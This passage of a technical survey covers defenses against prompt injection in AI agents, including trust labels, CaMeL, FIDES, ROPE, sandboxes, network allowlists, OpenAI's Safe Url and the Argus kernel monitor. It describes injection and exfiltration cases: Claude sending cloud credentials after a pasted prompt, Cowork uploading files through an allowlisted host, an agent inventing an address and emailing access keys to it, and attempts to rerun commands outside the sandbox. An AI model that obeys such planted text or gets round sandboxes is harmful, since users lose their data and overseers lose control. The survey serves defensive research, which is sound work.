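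Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a manager. Under plan-then-execute, the model first commits to two calls, one that reads the calendar and one that emails the manager. Hostile text in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the body of the email.

Map-reduce limits an attacker more. If the task is to collect this month's invoices, a separate model reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can use a malicious file to make the model answer yes, but could get the same result by submitting a fake invoice.

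The action selector suits a customer service chatbot with a few fixed responses. An email assistant needs more freedom, so Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest plan-then-execute, dual LLM or code-then-execute. All three let untrusted data into the arguments of planned calls, so they need a way to track that data.

### Trust labels and how they spread

The simplest scheme gives every piece of data one of two labels, T for trusted or U for untrusted. When a program or a model combines x and y into a result z, the label of the result is

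ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

where ⊔, known as the join, picks the less trusted of the two labels. Two trusted inputs give a trusted result, while a summary of nineteen internal documents and one stranger's email is untrusted.

The rule is blunt because researchers can't yet reliably trace which parts of a model's input shaped its output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this an open problem and concludes that, for now, a model's output must carry the labels of everything the model read.

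Labels can also record who may read a piece of data. The join then keeps only the readers that both inputs share. If Maria, Tom and the user may read the project schedule, and Priya, Tom and the user may read the site notes, then only Tom and the user may read a message that draws on both.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe two checks that use these labels before a tool call runs. A call that could do harm passes the trust check only if

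ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = T

where ℓ_f is the label of the context in which the model decided on the call, and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the labels of its arguments. One untrusted item among them is enough to block the call. A looser policy can exempt an argument such as the body of a message.

The readership check applies to calls that send data out. If R is the set of recipients and S is the set of people who may read the data, the call passes only if

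R ⊆ S

This check limits the damage from an injection but doesn't prevent one, because a hijacked agent can send the schedule only to people who are already allowed to read it. A company can require both checks or just one. If it requires only the trust check, a user can still deliberately send a private file to an outsider, since the decision came from the user and not from something the agent read.

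### CaMeL on one request

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), combines code-then-execute with labels of this kind. Willison explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) with a request similar to "Send the report to the address in Anna's email." The planning model would write a program like the following.

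```
email   = get_latest_email(sender="Anna")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the address", email,
                                output=EmailAddress)
report  = get_file("report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

1. The planning model reads the request and the tool definitions and writes the program. It hasn't seen Anna's email and never will.
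2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program line by line, calls the mail tool. It stores the result under the name "email" and labels it as coming from an outside sender.
3. The interpreter passes the email to the quarantined model, which has no tools and must return something in the form of an email address. The result, "address", inherits the email's untrusted label.
4. The interpreter fetches the report, which has its own label.
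5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the policy for the mail tool. If the address is on a list of known recipients, the message goes out. If not, the interpreter asks the user.

Suppose Anna's email contains a hidden instruction to send the payroll file as well. The planning model never reads the instruction, and the program has no step that opens the payroll file, so the file isn't sent. Suppose instead that the hidden text causes the quarantined model to return a stranger's address. The program runs as written, but because the stranger isn't on the list, the interpreter stops and asks the user. A plain dual LLM agent would have sent the report to the stranger. Willison proposed that pattern in 2023 and credits the DeepMind researchers with finding this flaw.

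The same check also interrupts legitimate requests. If Anna's email gives a new colleague's address, the user gets the same question as in the attack and has to know which answer is right.

### What CaMeL guarantees and what it costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines CaMeL's main guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means the agent can follow only the paths in a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can select among the plan's existing branches but can't add one. If the program sets a reminder whenever an email mentions a deadline, a hostile email can at most trigger a needless reminder. The policy governs the data that flows along the permitted paths.

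*AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and DRIFT, a system that infers an expected sequence of actions from the request, on three of AgentDojo's four kinds of work. With GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, each defense cut attack success from 58.6% to 6.4% or less. Benign utility fell from 66.7% without a defense to at most 59.6% with either one.

Other measurements show larger losses. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that defenses of this type reduce completed tasks on AgentDojo by up to 30% and use more tokens than filters or trained resistance. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest,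 GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

Most of the failures happened because the planning model had committed to a program before it could see what the tools would return. CaMeL also needs better documentation than an ordinary agent. The planning model must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so someone has to describe every tool's output format. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to get reasonable results, though a developer needs to write them only once for each tool.

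Part of the added model use can be cheap, because extracting an address is easier than writing a program and a small quarantined model can do it. That model may even run on the user's own computer, in which case the provider of the planning model never receives the contents of the user's email.

As with Progent, CaMeL has fewer attacks to stop when the agent uses a newer model. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo tasks among several agents. Without a defense, fixed attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. Both newer models still completed fewer tasks with CaMeL, but its guarantee also covers attacks nobody has tried yet.

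### FIDES: hiding only what would lower trust

CaMeL keeps all tool results away from the planning model. FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, hides only those that would lower the trust label of the model's context. For an email, the model receives the trusted fields and a variable name in place of the body. It can pass the variable to another tool or to a quarantined model without reading the contents. It can also open the variable, but its context then becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks tool calls that require a trusted context.

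A policy can also consider how much information a value can carry. Suppose the user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, to add the meeting to the calendar. The planning model needs only a yes or no, so a quarantined model reads the emails and returns that answer. The planning model reads only this answer, which is a single bit and so can't hold an instruction. A hostile email could still cause a false "yes" and supply the details of a fake meeting, but it couldn't make the assistant send a file.

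Costa and colleagues tested several designs on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, but without the yes-or-no feature. The utility figures below are averages over the benchmark's four kinds of work, and the attack counts leave out cases that the researchers believed AgentDojo had scored wrongly.

| Design | Successful attacks | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy | 0 | 41.9% |
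| All untrusted results hidden, with policy | 0 | 45.9% |
| FIDES without policy | 21 | 60.6% |
| FIDES with policy | 0 | 50.0% |

The policy stops the attacks but reduces utility, and selective hiding recovers some of that utility. Without the policy, FIDES could open a hostile email and then act on it.

The zeros are partly due to how Costa and colleagues assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A company doesn't have a list of future attacks, so it would have to either distrust more fields, which would reduce utility further, or risk trusting one that an attacker can write to.

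### Counting approvals as well as completed tasks

Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that comparing these systems with an undefended agent makes them look worse than they are. Many real agents already stop for a person's approval before any consequential action. The 84% for an undefended agent therefore depends on unlimited approvals, while the 50% for FIDES requires none.

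Their own system, PRUDENTIA, runs on top of FIDES and tells the planning model about the labels and policies so it can look for a plan that complies. Before opening an untrusted variable, the model must explain why it needs to and list the calls it plans to make afterward. It can also ask the user to endorse the data, which relabels it as trusted. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, the user can endorse it once instead of giving ten separate approvals.

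The following results are for AgentDojo with the model o3-mini. The last column counts approvals over all completed tasks.

| Design | Tasks completed without any approval | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential call | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| The same agent with labels, asking only when a check fails | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | About 17 |

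PRUDENTIA did not always complete more tasks overall. With o4-mini, it completed 73.2%, compared with 75.7% for FIDES, but needed 19.2 approvals instead of 36.8. On WASP, a benchmark in which agents comment on or upvote posts on simulated websites, it stopped every attack and needed no approvals, because the agent never had to read a post to decide what to do next.

These figures don't capture the risk that a user endorses the wrong thing. A user who endorses an email containing a hidden instruction also approves every later call that the instruction leads to, whereas separate questions about ten calls would have given the user ten chances to notice.

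Better planning models have also recovered some utility. When Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the reasoning model o1, the share of travel tasks FIDES completed rose from 41% to 68%, mainly because o1 handled the variables correctly. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) instead changes the design so that quarantined models may call tools after reading untrusted text, as long as the labels permit each call. For example, a model that had read a stranger's email could still look something up, even if it couldn't send mail.

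### ROPE: choosing trusted sources for each task

CaMeL treats the address in Anna's email as untrusted even though the user asked for that address. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the user's request to determine which sources to trust. Its rules, like ToolFence's argument rules, concern where a value came from, but they also rely on identities that a platform has authenticated.

Someone first lists every tool that can change or send something, along with the arguments that could do harm, and gives each argument a default rule. For Anna's request, ROPE would then work as follows:

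1. A model called the router reads the request and trusted account facts, such as the user's contacts. It names Anna's address as a source and decides that the recipient must appear either in the request or in something Anna wrote. It sees no tool results.
2. The agent works normally. It reads whatever it needs, in any order, with no fixed plan.
3. Meanwhile, a separate program records the authenticated sender of each email. A stranger who signs as Anna still has a stranger's address.
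4. When the agent proposes to send the report, the program checks that the recipient appears in one of the permitted texts. No model takes part in this check.

ROPE can also accept values from the user's own protected records, such as the product numbers in past orders. Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text that an attacker could write never reaches an argument with a rule of this kind, provided the platform's records of origin are accurate and the list of arguments is complete. Rewording the hostile text can't change the decision about a given value.

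ROPE was compared with eleven other defenses on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often require an agent to change its plan. These are some of the results for GPT-4o-mini.

| Defense | Benign utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 49.6% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 14.6% |
| DRIFT | 18.3% | 3.2% |
| ROPE | 36.7% | 0.3% |

Across four models, ROPE held attack success to 0.3% or less. It kept 84% of the undefended agent's completed tasks with GPT-4o, but only 59% with Gemini-2.5-Flash. The automatic attacker from *AutoDojo* had almost no effect on ROPE, but on one model it raised attack success against DRIFT from 7.1% to 28.5%.

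The advantage is smaller on AgentDojo, where users usually spell out what they want. Attacks on ROPE succeeded 3.7% to 4.6% of the time there, and Progent and DRIFT offered a similar balance of security and utility.

Much of ROPE's utility depends on a capable router, the model that can loosen its default rules. With the default rules alone, GPT-4o-mini completed 25.0% of the AgentDyn tasks and no attack succeeded. Adding Claude Opus 4.8 as the router raised completion to 36.7%. Cheaper routers loosened more rules than they should have, and attack success rose to between 1.6% and 5.8%. A company can forbid the router to loosen any default. This brought attack success back to zero with every router tested, but with the cheaper routers the agent completed 15.0% to 18.3% of the tasks.

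Anna's email also exposes a gap in ROPE's assumptions. The platform certifies who sent a message, but the message may include text the sender didn't write. If Anna forwards a thread in which a stranger gave an address, a program that attributes the whole message to Anna will accept the stranger's address too.

### Tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads

An agent can't plan all its calls in advance for a request such as "do what John's email asks", because the calls depend on what the email says. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether one fixed sequence of calls could complete them whatever the data turned out to be. The share that could not be completed this way was 5% for office tasks, 43.8% for banking tasks and 42.9% for Slack tasks. AgentDyn has more such tasks, and Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's tasks with any of the four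 models they tried.

An agent that can't see the data may also guess at it. Ma and colleagues describe a run with PFI, a defense that masks untrusted content, in which a user asked the agent to send access keys to a coworker whose address was in the inbox. PFI had masked the address, so the agent made one up and sent the keys there.

ROPE lets the agent change its plan but still requires an acceptable source for each guarded value. In one test, the user asked the agent to download an electricity bill from a website and pay it. The payee's account number appeared only in the bill, which an attacker could have altered, so ROPE blocked the payment. Across both benchmarks, ROPE blocked at least one call in 96 of the ordinary tasks that failed, and in 83 of them the needed value came only from text an attacker could have altered. Checking where a value came from can't distinguish the real account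 number from a false one in the same document. The user can solve the problem by supplying the payee, but that means doing part of the agent's job.

### False content that changes no instruction

Control-flow integrity keeps untrusted data from changing which actions the agent takes, but it doesn't ensure that the content those actions handle is accurate. When the office assistant summarizes three emails for a colleague, a hostile email can make the quarantined model return an empty or misleading summary. The assistant still follows its plan and sends that summary to the right person.

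Most of the attacks that got past ROPE were of this kind. Ma and colleagues examined all 51 that succeeded in their main tests. In 23, the agent recommended a hotel the attacker was promoting in its answer, with no tool call. In another 21, the agent sent harmful content to a permitted recipient, such as a phishing link to a colleague the user had named. In the remaining seven, the user had let a sensitive value depend entirely on text that an attacker could write.

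A fixed program may also fail to catch accidental errors. In several of the maintenance tasks that Peters-Gill and colleagues ran, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. An ordinary agent might have noticed the substitution when it read the reply, but the program continued with the wrong data.

A stricter policy could require that the text of a message be trusted too. The assistant would then need approval to send anyone a summary of outside email, and people use such assistants largely for tasks like that.

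### Labels that spread until most actions need approval

Because a result inherits the least trusted label among its inputs, the context's trust level can only fall as a session goes on. If the office assistant reads a newsletter in the morning and keeps it in context, every message and calendar change for the rest of the day fails the trust check. The set of people allowed to read the results shrinks in the same way. Once the context contains both the schedule and the payroll file, the user may be the only permitted reader left, in which case the assistant can't reply to Maria even about something unrelated to either file.

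Hiding data in variables delays this, since an unopened variable doesn't affect the context. Costa and colleagues also mention a method that identifies which messages influenced an answer, then regenerates the answer from those alone so it can carry a looser label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes replacing fixed labels with estimates of how much an output reveals about each input. That would block fewer legitimate actions, but an estimate can be wrong, so the check would lose the certainty that justifies its drawbacks.

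PRUDENTIA also lets people override trust labels, but not secrecy labels, because whether private data may go to someone usually depends on the message. Kolluri and colleagues prefer a separate approval for each call that would send private data.

### Mistakes in policies, labels and code

All these systems enforce the policy they are given, even if it is wrong. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says anything requiring end users to think about security policies makes him "deeply nervous". ROPE shifts that work from end users to whoever lists the sensitive arguments, but any argument left off the list is unprotected.

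Labels can also be missing, because few existing tools supply them. MCP's proposed sensitivity labels would help only with honest servers. *APPA* (2026) lets a company add labels gradually. When a check needs a label that a tool didn't supply, the system runs an approved routine to assign one.

The guarantees also assume that the tool definitions can be trusted. CaMeL's planning model reads them before it writes the program, so malicious instructions in a weather tool's description, for example, could shape the plan. Kolluri et al. and Ma et al. both exclude this attack from their threat models.

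Finally, data can influence a program without any of its text being copied. Suppose a program starts with "urgent" set to false and changes it to true if an email mentions a deadline. The value contains nothing from the email, yet the email determined it. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL's interpreter can miss such dependencies, particularly when the program skips the branch that would have changed the value. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data between requests, includes the condition in the calculation:

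λ_eff = pc ⊔ λ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(xₙ)

Here λ(x₁) to λ(xₙ) are the labels of the data a step uses, and pc is the label of the conditions that led the program to that step.

FIDES deliberately leaves this influence out of its secrecy guarantee, so an observer might learn something private from which tools the agent calls and in what order. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticizes the omission because an agent can leak data efficiently through its choices. Costa and colleagues had already argued that a stricter rule would forbid almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret, which would rule out most of the office assistant's replies to clients.

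### When one agent calls another

Developers often have one agent take the user's request and others handle mail or files. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't protect the group. In their demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, and the applicant database contained a hostile instruction. The coordinating agent correctly treated the summary as data, but then pasted it into its instructions to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole text as a request from its user and planned an extra email to an outsider.

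Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains or depends on a tool's output. The other carries labeled data, which never reaches the receiving agent's planning model. On the divided AgentDojo tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defense, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, the second channel lowered the task completion rate by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL works only where agents form a strict hierarchy, because agents that share a memory or write to one another freely have no single boundary where an interpreter could separate instructions from data.

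## Isolating execution and limiting where data can go

CaMeL and similar systems check each tool call, which works well when every tool does one known thing. But a coding agent's main tool is often a shell, where one command can read any file the user can read and send it anywhere. The controls in this section restrict the programs an agent runs and the connections those programs open, so they can still work after a prompt injection succeeds.

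Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a tester persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt read like routine setup instructions but included a request to send cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, defenses that compare the agent's behavior with the user's wishes had no mismatch to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing connections would have worked.

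| Control | What enforces it | Why text in the context can't change it |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed process | The operating system or a virtual machine | The limits apply to every program inside, whatever led the agent to start it |
| File-system boundary | The same | A program gets an error, or finds no file at all, outside the permitted folders |
| Credentials kept outside | A proxy or key store in a separate process | The model and its programs never hold the secret |
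| Network allowlist | A proxy outside the sandbox | The proxy checks the destination and ignores the reason for the request |
| Logged-out browsing | A browser session without the user's logins | Websites treat the agent as a stranger |

### Sandboxes and file boundaries

A sandbox limits what a running program can reach. Claude Code's sandbox uses operating system features (Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux) and covers shell commands and every program they start. According to Anthropic's documentation, these commands can by default write only to the project folder and a temporary folder, but they can read most of the computer, including credential files unless the user blocks them.

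Inside the project folder, the sandbox also blocks writes to the settings files that Claude Code loads at startup, because a command that could edit them could gain more access in the next session. No ordinary permission rule can lift this block.

Anthropic uses stronger isolation in other products. In the claude.ai chat product, Claude runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts only for the session. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that has its own operating-system kernel and access only to the folders the user has chosen. A folder can be read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. If the office assistant had read-only access to the project folder, it could attach the schedule to an email, but hostile text couldn't make it alter or erase the file.

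The choice also depends on who uses the agent. A developer can often judge whether a shell command is safe, so Claude Code lets its users make exceptions. Most office workers can't, which is why Anthropic gave Cowork a fixed boundary.

File and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out any file it can read, and without file limits, it could change the system to regain network access. With both in place, Claude Code can run many commands without asking first, which cut approval prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use.

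### Credentials the agent never holds

An agent rarely needs to see the credentials it uses. In the web version of Claude Code, the program that exchanges code with GitHub has only a limited credential, which it sends to a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the credential and the requested operation, including whether new code is going to the permitted branch. It then adds the real GitHub token and forwards the request. A hijacked agent could still push bad code to that branch, but it couldn't steal the token.

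On a user's own machine, Claude Code can give commands a placeholder instead of a real password or key. A proxy substitutes the real value only in requests to hosts the user has approved for that credential. If a command sends the placeholder anywhere else, the recipient gets a useless string. The proxy must decrypt traffic to make the substitution. This feature is still experimental.

Logged-out browsing applies the same idea to websites. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers offer a mode in which the agent acts without the user's credentials. The office assistant could look up a building's opening hours this way, but no web page could make it access the user's bank account. It also couldn't do anything that requires being logged in, such as changing a booking.

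### Network allowlists

A network allowlist lists the hosts a program may contact. On Linux, a sandboxed command in Claude Code has no network connection of its own and can reach the internet only through a proxy, which checks each requested hostname against the allowlist. The list starts empty. Requests to unlisted hosts normally wait for approval, but an administrator can have the proxy refuse them all.

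In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested an agent without such a limit by asking it to summarize web pages whose titles or metadata contained hostile instructions. Over 480 runs, the agent sent out private data about 89% of the time, and in 95% of those cases a check of its final answer detected nothing. Domain allowlists and checks on redirects protected the data considerably better than changes to the prompt did. The agent used a small, old model, so the 89% rate is weak evidence about current ones. The advantage of allowlists should be more likely to hold for current models, because the proxy applies the same rule whichever model makes the request.

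ChatGPT has a stricter option called Lockdown Mode. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), browsing in this mode uses only cached pages, so it sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. A hostile page can't change this because the model has no access to live browsing.

The protection takes away many of the features people use agents for. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists agent mode, Deep Research (which writes reports from many sources) and file downloads among the disabled features, and search results may be out of date. Companies can still enable selected apps, which leaves some risk of leaks. The mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has separate settings for permitted domains and types of request.

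### Safe Url and other link checks

Most users need live web access, but the address of a page an agent requests can carry private data to the site's operator. OpenAI's control for this is Safe Url, and *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the test Safe Url uses.

Suppose hostile text in Maria's email leads the office assistant to request a stranger's web page, with the project's budget written into the address. Safe Url would handle the request like this:

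1. Before anything leaves, the system takes the exact address the assistant wants to open.
2. It looks for that address in an index of public pages. A crawler built the index without access to anyone's conversations or accounts.
3. If the address is there, the page loads automatically. An address that was already public is unlikely to contain something the assistant has just learned from its user.
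4. If the address isn't there, the system treats it as a possible leak to a third party. It either shows the user what the request would send and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the assistant to try another way.

The address containing the budget wouldn't be in the index, so the request would stop at step 4. The system doesn't have to recognize the budget as private or the email as hostile. According to OpenAI, the mechanism covers page visits and bookmarks in its Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research. Apps inside ChatGPT run in a sandbox that detects unexpected communication and asks the user about it.

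OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites too weak because a trusted site may redirect the request to an untrusted one. It also expected such a list to cause so many warnings that people would click through them. Checking exact addresses can also cause false alarms. If Maria sent a link to a private document, the check could flag it because a public crawler would never have seen that address. OpenAI's posts don't report how often Safe Url interrupts harmless requests or misses a leak.

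Claude's web fetch tool checks addresses against the conversation instead of an index. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude can open only addresses that the user supplied or that earlier searches and fetched pages returned, not ones it constructs itself. If the user pastes in Maria's private link, Claude can open it without a warning, and Anthropic doesn't need to maintain a crawler for the check.

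The tool was vulnerable because it could follow links in the pages it fetched, and an attacker can write those links. Willison (2026) described how a researcher used this gap to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Willison reported that Anthropic closed the gap by no longer letting the tool follow links found inside fetched pages. The drawback is that Claude can no longer use the tool to click from one page to the next.

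OpenAI's index avoids that gap but leaves a smaller one. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* points out that an agent's choice among public addresses can still reveal small amounts of information, and suggests caching pages or stopping an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. The security researcher who wrote it reported the original problem to OpenAI in 2023. The researcher also notes that OpenAI's first link check, from December 2023, was missing from its macOS and iOS apps, and that a check protects only the features whose developers remember to use it.

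### Enforcement in the operating-system kernel

Programs read files, start other programs and open connections by making system calls, which are requests to the operating system's kernel. In November 2026, Kashyap and colleagues presented Argus, a defense that observes these calls on Linux. It uses eBPF, which runs small, verified programs inside the kernel, and doesn't require changes to the agent or its model.

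Argus bases what it allows on the user's request, whereas an ordinary sandbox has fixed limits. For example, a user might ask a coding agent to fix a failing test in a project where one file contains an instruction to upload a cloud credential.

1. Argus captures the request and accepts only text that it can match to the user's own input. A model lists the files and hosts the request names, and Argus discards any that don't appear there word for word.
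2. The kernel programs record what the agent and its child processes do. File reads and edits within the project proceed normally. Argus holds four kinds of operation until it has authorized them: sending data over the network, changing files elsewhere, deleting files that existed before the session, and signaling unrelated processes.
3. Argus compares the target of a held operation with the permissions, first by name and then by its true path or network address. If neither matches, a separate language model judges whether the operation fits the request. It must approve with a confidence of at least 0.7.
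4. If nothing authorizes the upload, Argus kills the process attempting it. The agent keeps running, receives an error and can continue fixing the test. After ten such interventions, Argus ends the session.

Argus also tracks sensitive data between steps. It marks any process that opens a credential file, and the mark spreads to the files that process writes and the processes it starts. Marked processes can't rely on the general allowlist, so the language model must review their uploads even to commonly approved hosts.

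Kashyap and colleagues ran 126 attacks and 43 ordinary tasks five times each, with real shell commands, and counted an attack as successful if it worked even once.

| Agent's model | Attack success without → with Argus | Ordinary runs with a false alarm | Tasks completed without → with Argus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% → 38.9% | 0% | 98.4% → 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% → 27.9% | 4.7% | 100% → 98.4% |
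| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% → 0% | 0% | 96.8% → 96.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% → 36.9% | 27.9% | 98.4% → 97.6% |

Argus kept nearly all of the agents' usefulness, even with GLM-5.2, because a false alarm usually stops one process and the agent can work around it. On the same tests with GPT-5.1, CaMeL allowed 45.2% of attacks and completed 77.0% of tasks. Under Argus, more than a third of attacks still succeeded against two of the agents. Argus was best at stopping attacks that ran an obviously foreign command and worst at stopping those that used web requests or file reads resembling normal work. With GPT-5.1, attacks delivered through search results still succeeded 80% of the time.

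These failures show a limit of enforcement in the kernel. The kernel can reliably stop a forbidden operation, but Argus must first decide which operations the user's request forbids, and it uses a language model to decide unclear cases. The model reads file names and command arguments that an attacker may have influenced, so this part of Argus is probabilistic. With Opus 4.7, Argus stopped all six adaptive attacks on its authorization rules, but with GPT-5.1 and GLM-5.2 the attack success rate stayed at 50%, the same as without Argus. Six attacks are a small sample. A fixed network limit would have left less for an attacker to probe.

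The only delay Kashyap and colleagues measured was the 21.2 milliseconds Argus takes to attach to an agent. They call the overhead negligible but don't report how long Argus holds operations, some of which wait for a language model's answer. Argus also follows only one family of processes on one Linux machine. If the office assistant's mail tool ran on a remote server, Argus could check the connection to that server but wouldn't check who received the email.

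### What isolation costs

Each new capability needs configuration. A build tool may need permission to write to another folder, a package manager needs access to its download site, and a masked credential needs a list of hosts that may receive it. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Even when it is on, commands run without it if a required component is missing, unless an administrator has configured Claude Code to refuse to start.

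Some programs fail even with the right permissions. Docker, which runs software in containers, doesn't work inside the sandbox. Most database drivers don't use the proxy, so they can't connect even to an approved host. The user can exclude these programs from the sandbox, but they then run with all of the user's access.

Claude can also try to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox. Depending on the settings, a person or a classifier decides whether to allow it, or the command runs without review. When this option is on, hostile text can influence whether the sandbox applies, because it can influence which commands Claude tries to run outside it. Administrators can turn the option off, but then commands that can't run inside the sandbox fail.

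Virtual machines cause different problems. In Cowork's first version, the whole agent ran inside one, so the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and kept code execution inside. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some had to reach programs on the user's computer. Their safety now depends on the user or administrator choosing trustworthy servers. Companies' own security software also can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators export logs, but only after the activity has happened.

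Allowlists need maintenance for as long as people use the agent. A list that is too short causes failures or repeated requests for approval, and people under pressure to finish work may approve a whole domain when they need only one page. Old entries are easy to forget because an unnecessary permission causes no visible error.

### When the destination is permitted

The main gap in isolation is that attackers can also use some permitted destinations. Cowork had to contact Anthropic's servers, so its allowlist included them. An outside researcher showed that a file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the hostname was on the allowlist.

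Anthropic now treats allowlisting a domain as permission to use every function available there. Its fix was a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that accepts requests to Anthropic only if they carry the session's own token, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. Anthropic says the standard isolation software in its products held up, while the proxy it had written itself failed.

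Broad domains create the same problem on a larger scale. Anyone can open an account on GitHub, so a list that includes github.com allows uploads to strangers as well as colleagues. Claude Code's proxy normally accepts the hostname a program gives it and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so Anthropic warns that a program might reach a host that isn't on the list. A company that needs a stronger guarantee can install its own proxy to decrypt and inspect the traffic.

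For the office assistant, the permitted destination is the mail server. If hostile text leads the assistant to email the payroll file to a stranger, the message leaves through a connection that the network rules must allow. Only a control that checks the recipient, such as the send-mail policy described earlier, can stop it. Anthropic could make a similar distinction between accounts because it issues the session tokens for its own service. An employer that allows an outside file-sharing site would need a proxy that can distinguish the company's account on that site from other accounts.

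## Approval by people and by automated reviewers

A person who reads an email before the agent sends it can stop one that every network rule would allow. Most agents therefore ask for approval at some point. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code in Manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. A long session can produce hundreds of these requests, and people tend to answer them less carefully as the session goes on. Anthropic and OpenAI now let a second model answer most of them.

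### Why prompts weaken with use

Approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests without paying attention to them, is older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites earlier research in which few phone users read or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app, and people accepted consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. With agents, the approval prompt may also lack the information needed to judge the action. If the office assistant asks to send Maria a file called "Project schedule", the prompt doesn't show whether someone has pasted the payroll into the file's last page.

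When a coding agent asks to run a script, such as a setup script, the request can look routine, but a user who approves it authorizes whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 problem reports partly to inadequate review by the user. In 80 of them, the agent's actions went through without a real decision, often because the user had turned approval prompts off. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

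*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the reviewer has to pursue their own goal while also checking the agent's choices and foreseeing the consequences of each step, often at a faster pace than they can follow.

Asking a person to approve more actions can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical reviewers, one who gets five requests and one who gets hundreds. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second reviewer is clicking "approve" without reading, so a malicious action at that point goes through. Under the safest policy, the agent would then ask for approval of fewer actions than it could.

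Developers describe much the same experience. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues consider an underestimate because it is self-reported. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But about three-quarters said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully.

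### How people use Claude Code's prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the figure doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic contrasts it with plans, the outlines Claude presents before starting a larger task, which users reject 39% of the time. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another design, not because they see a danger, but the same users evidently do read and object when asked about the work as a whole.

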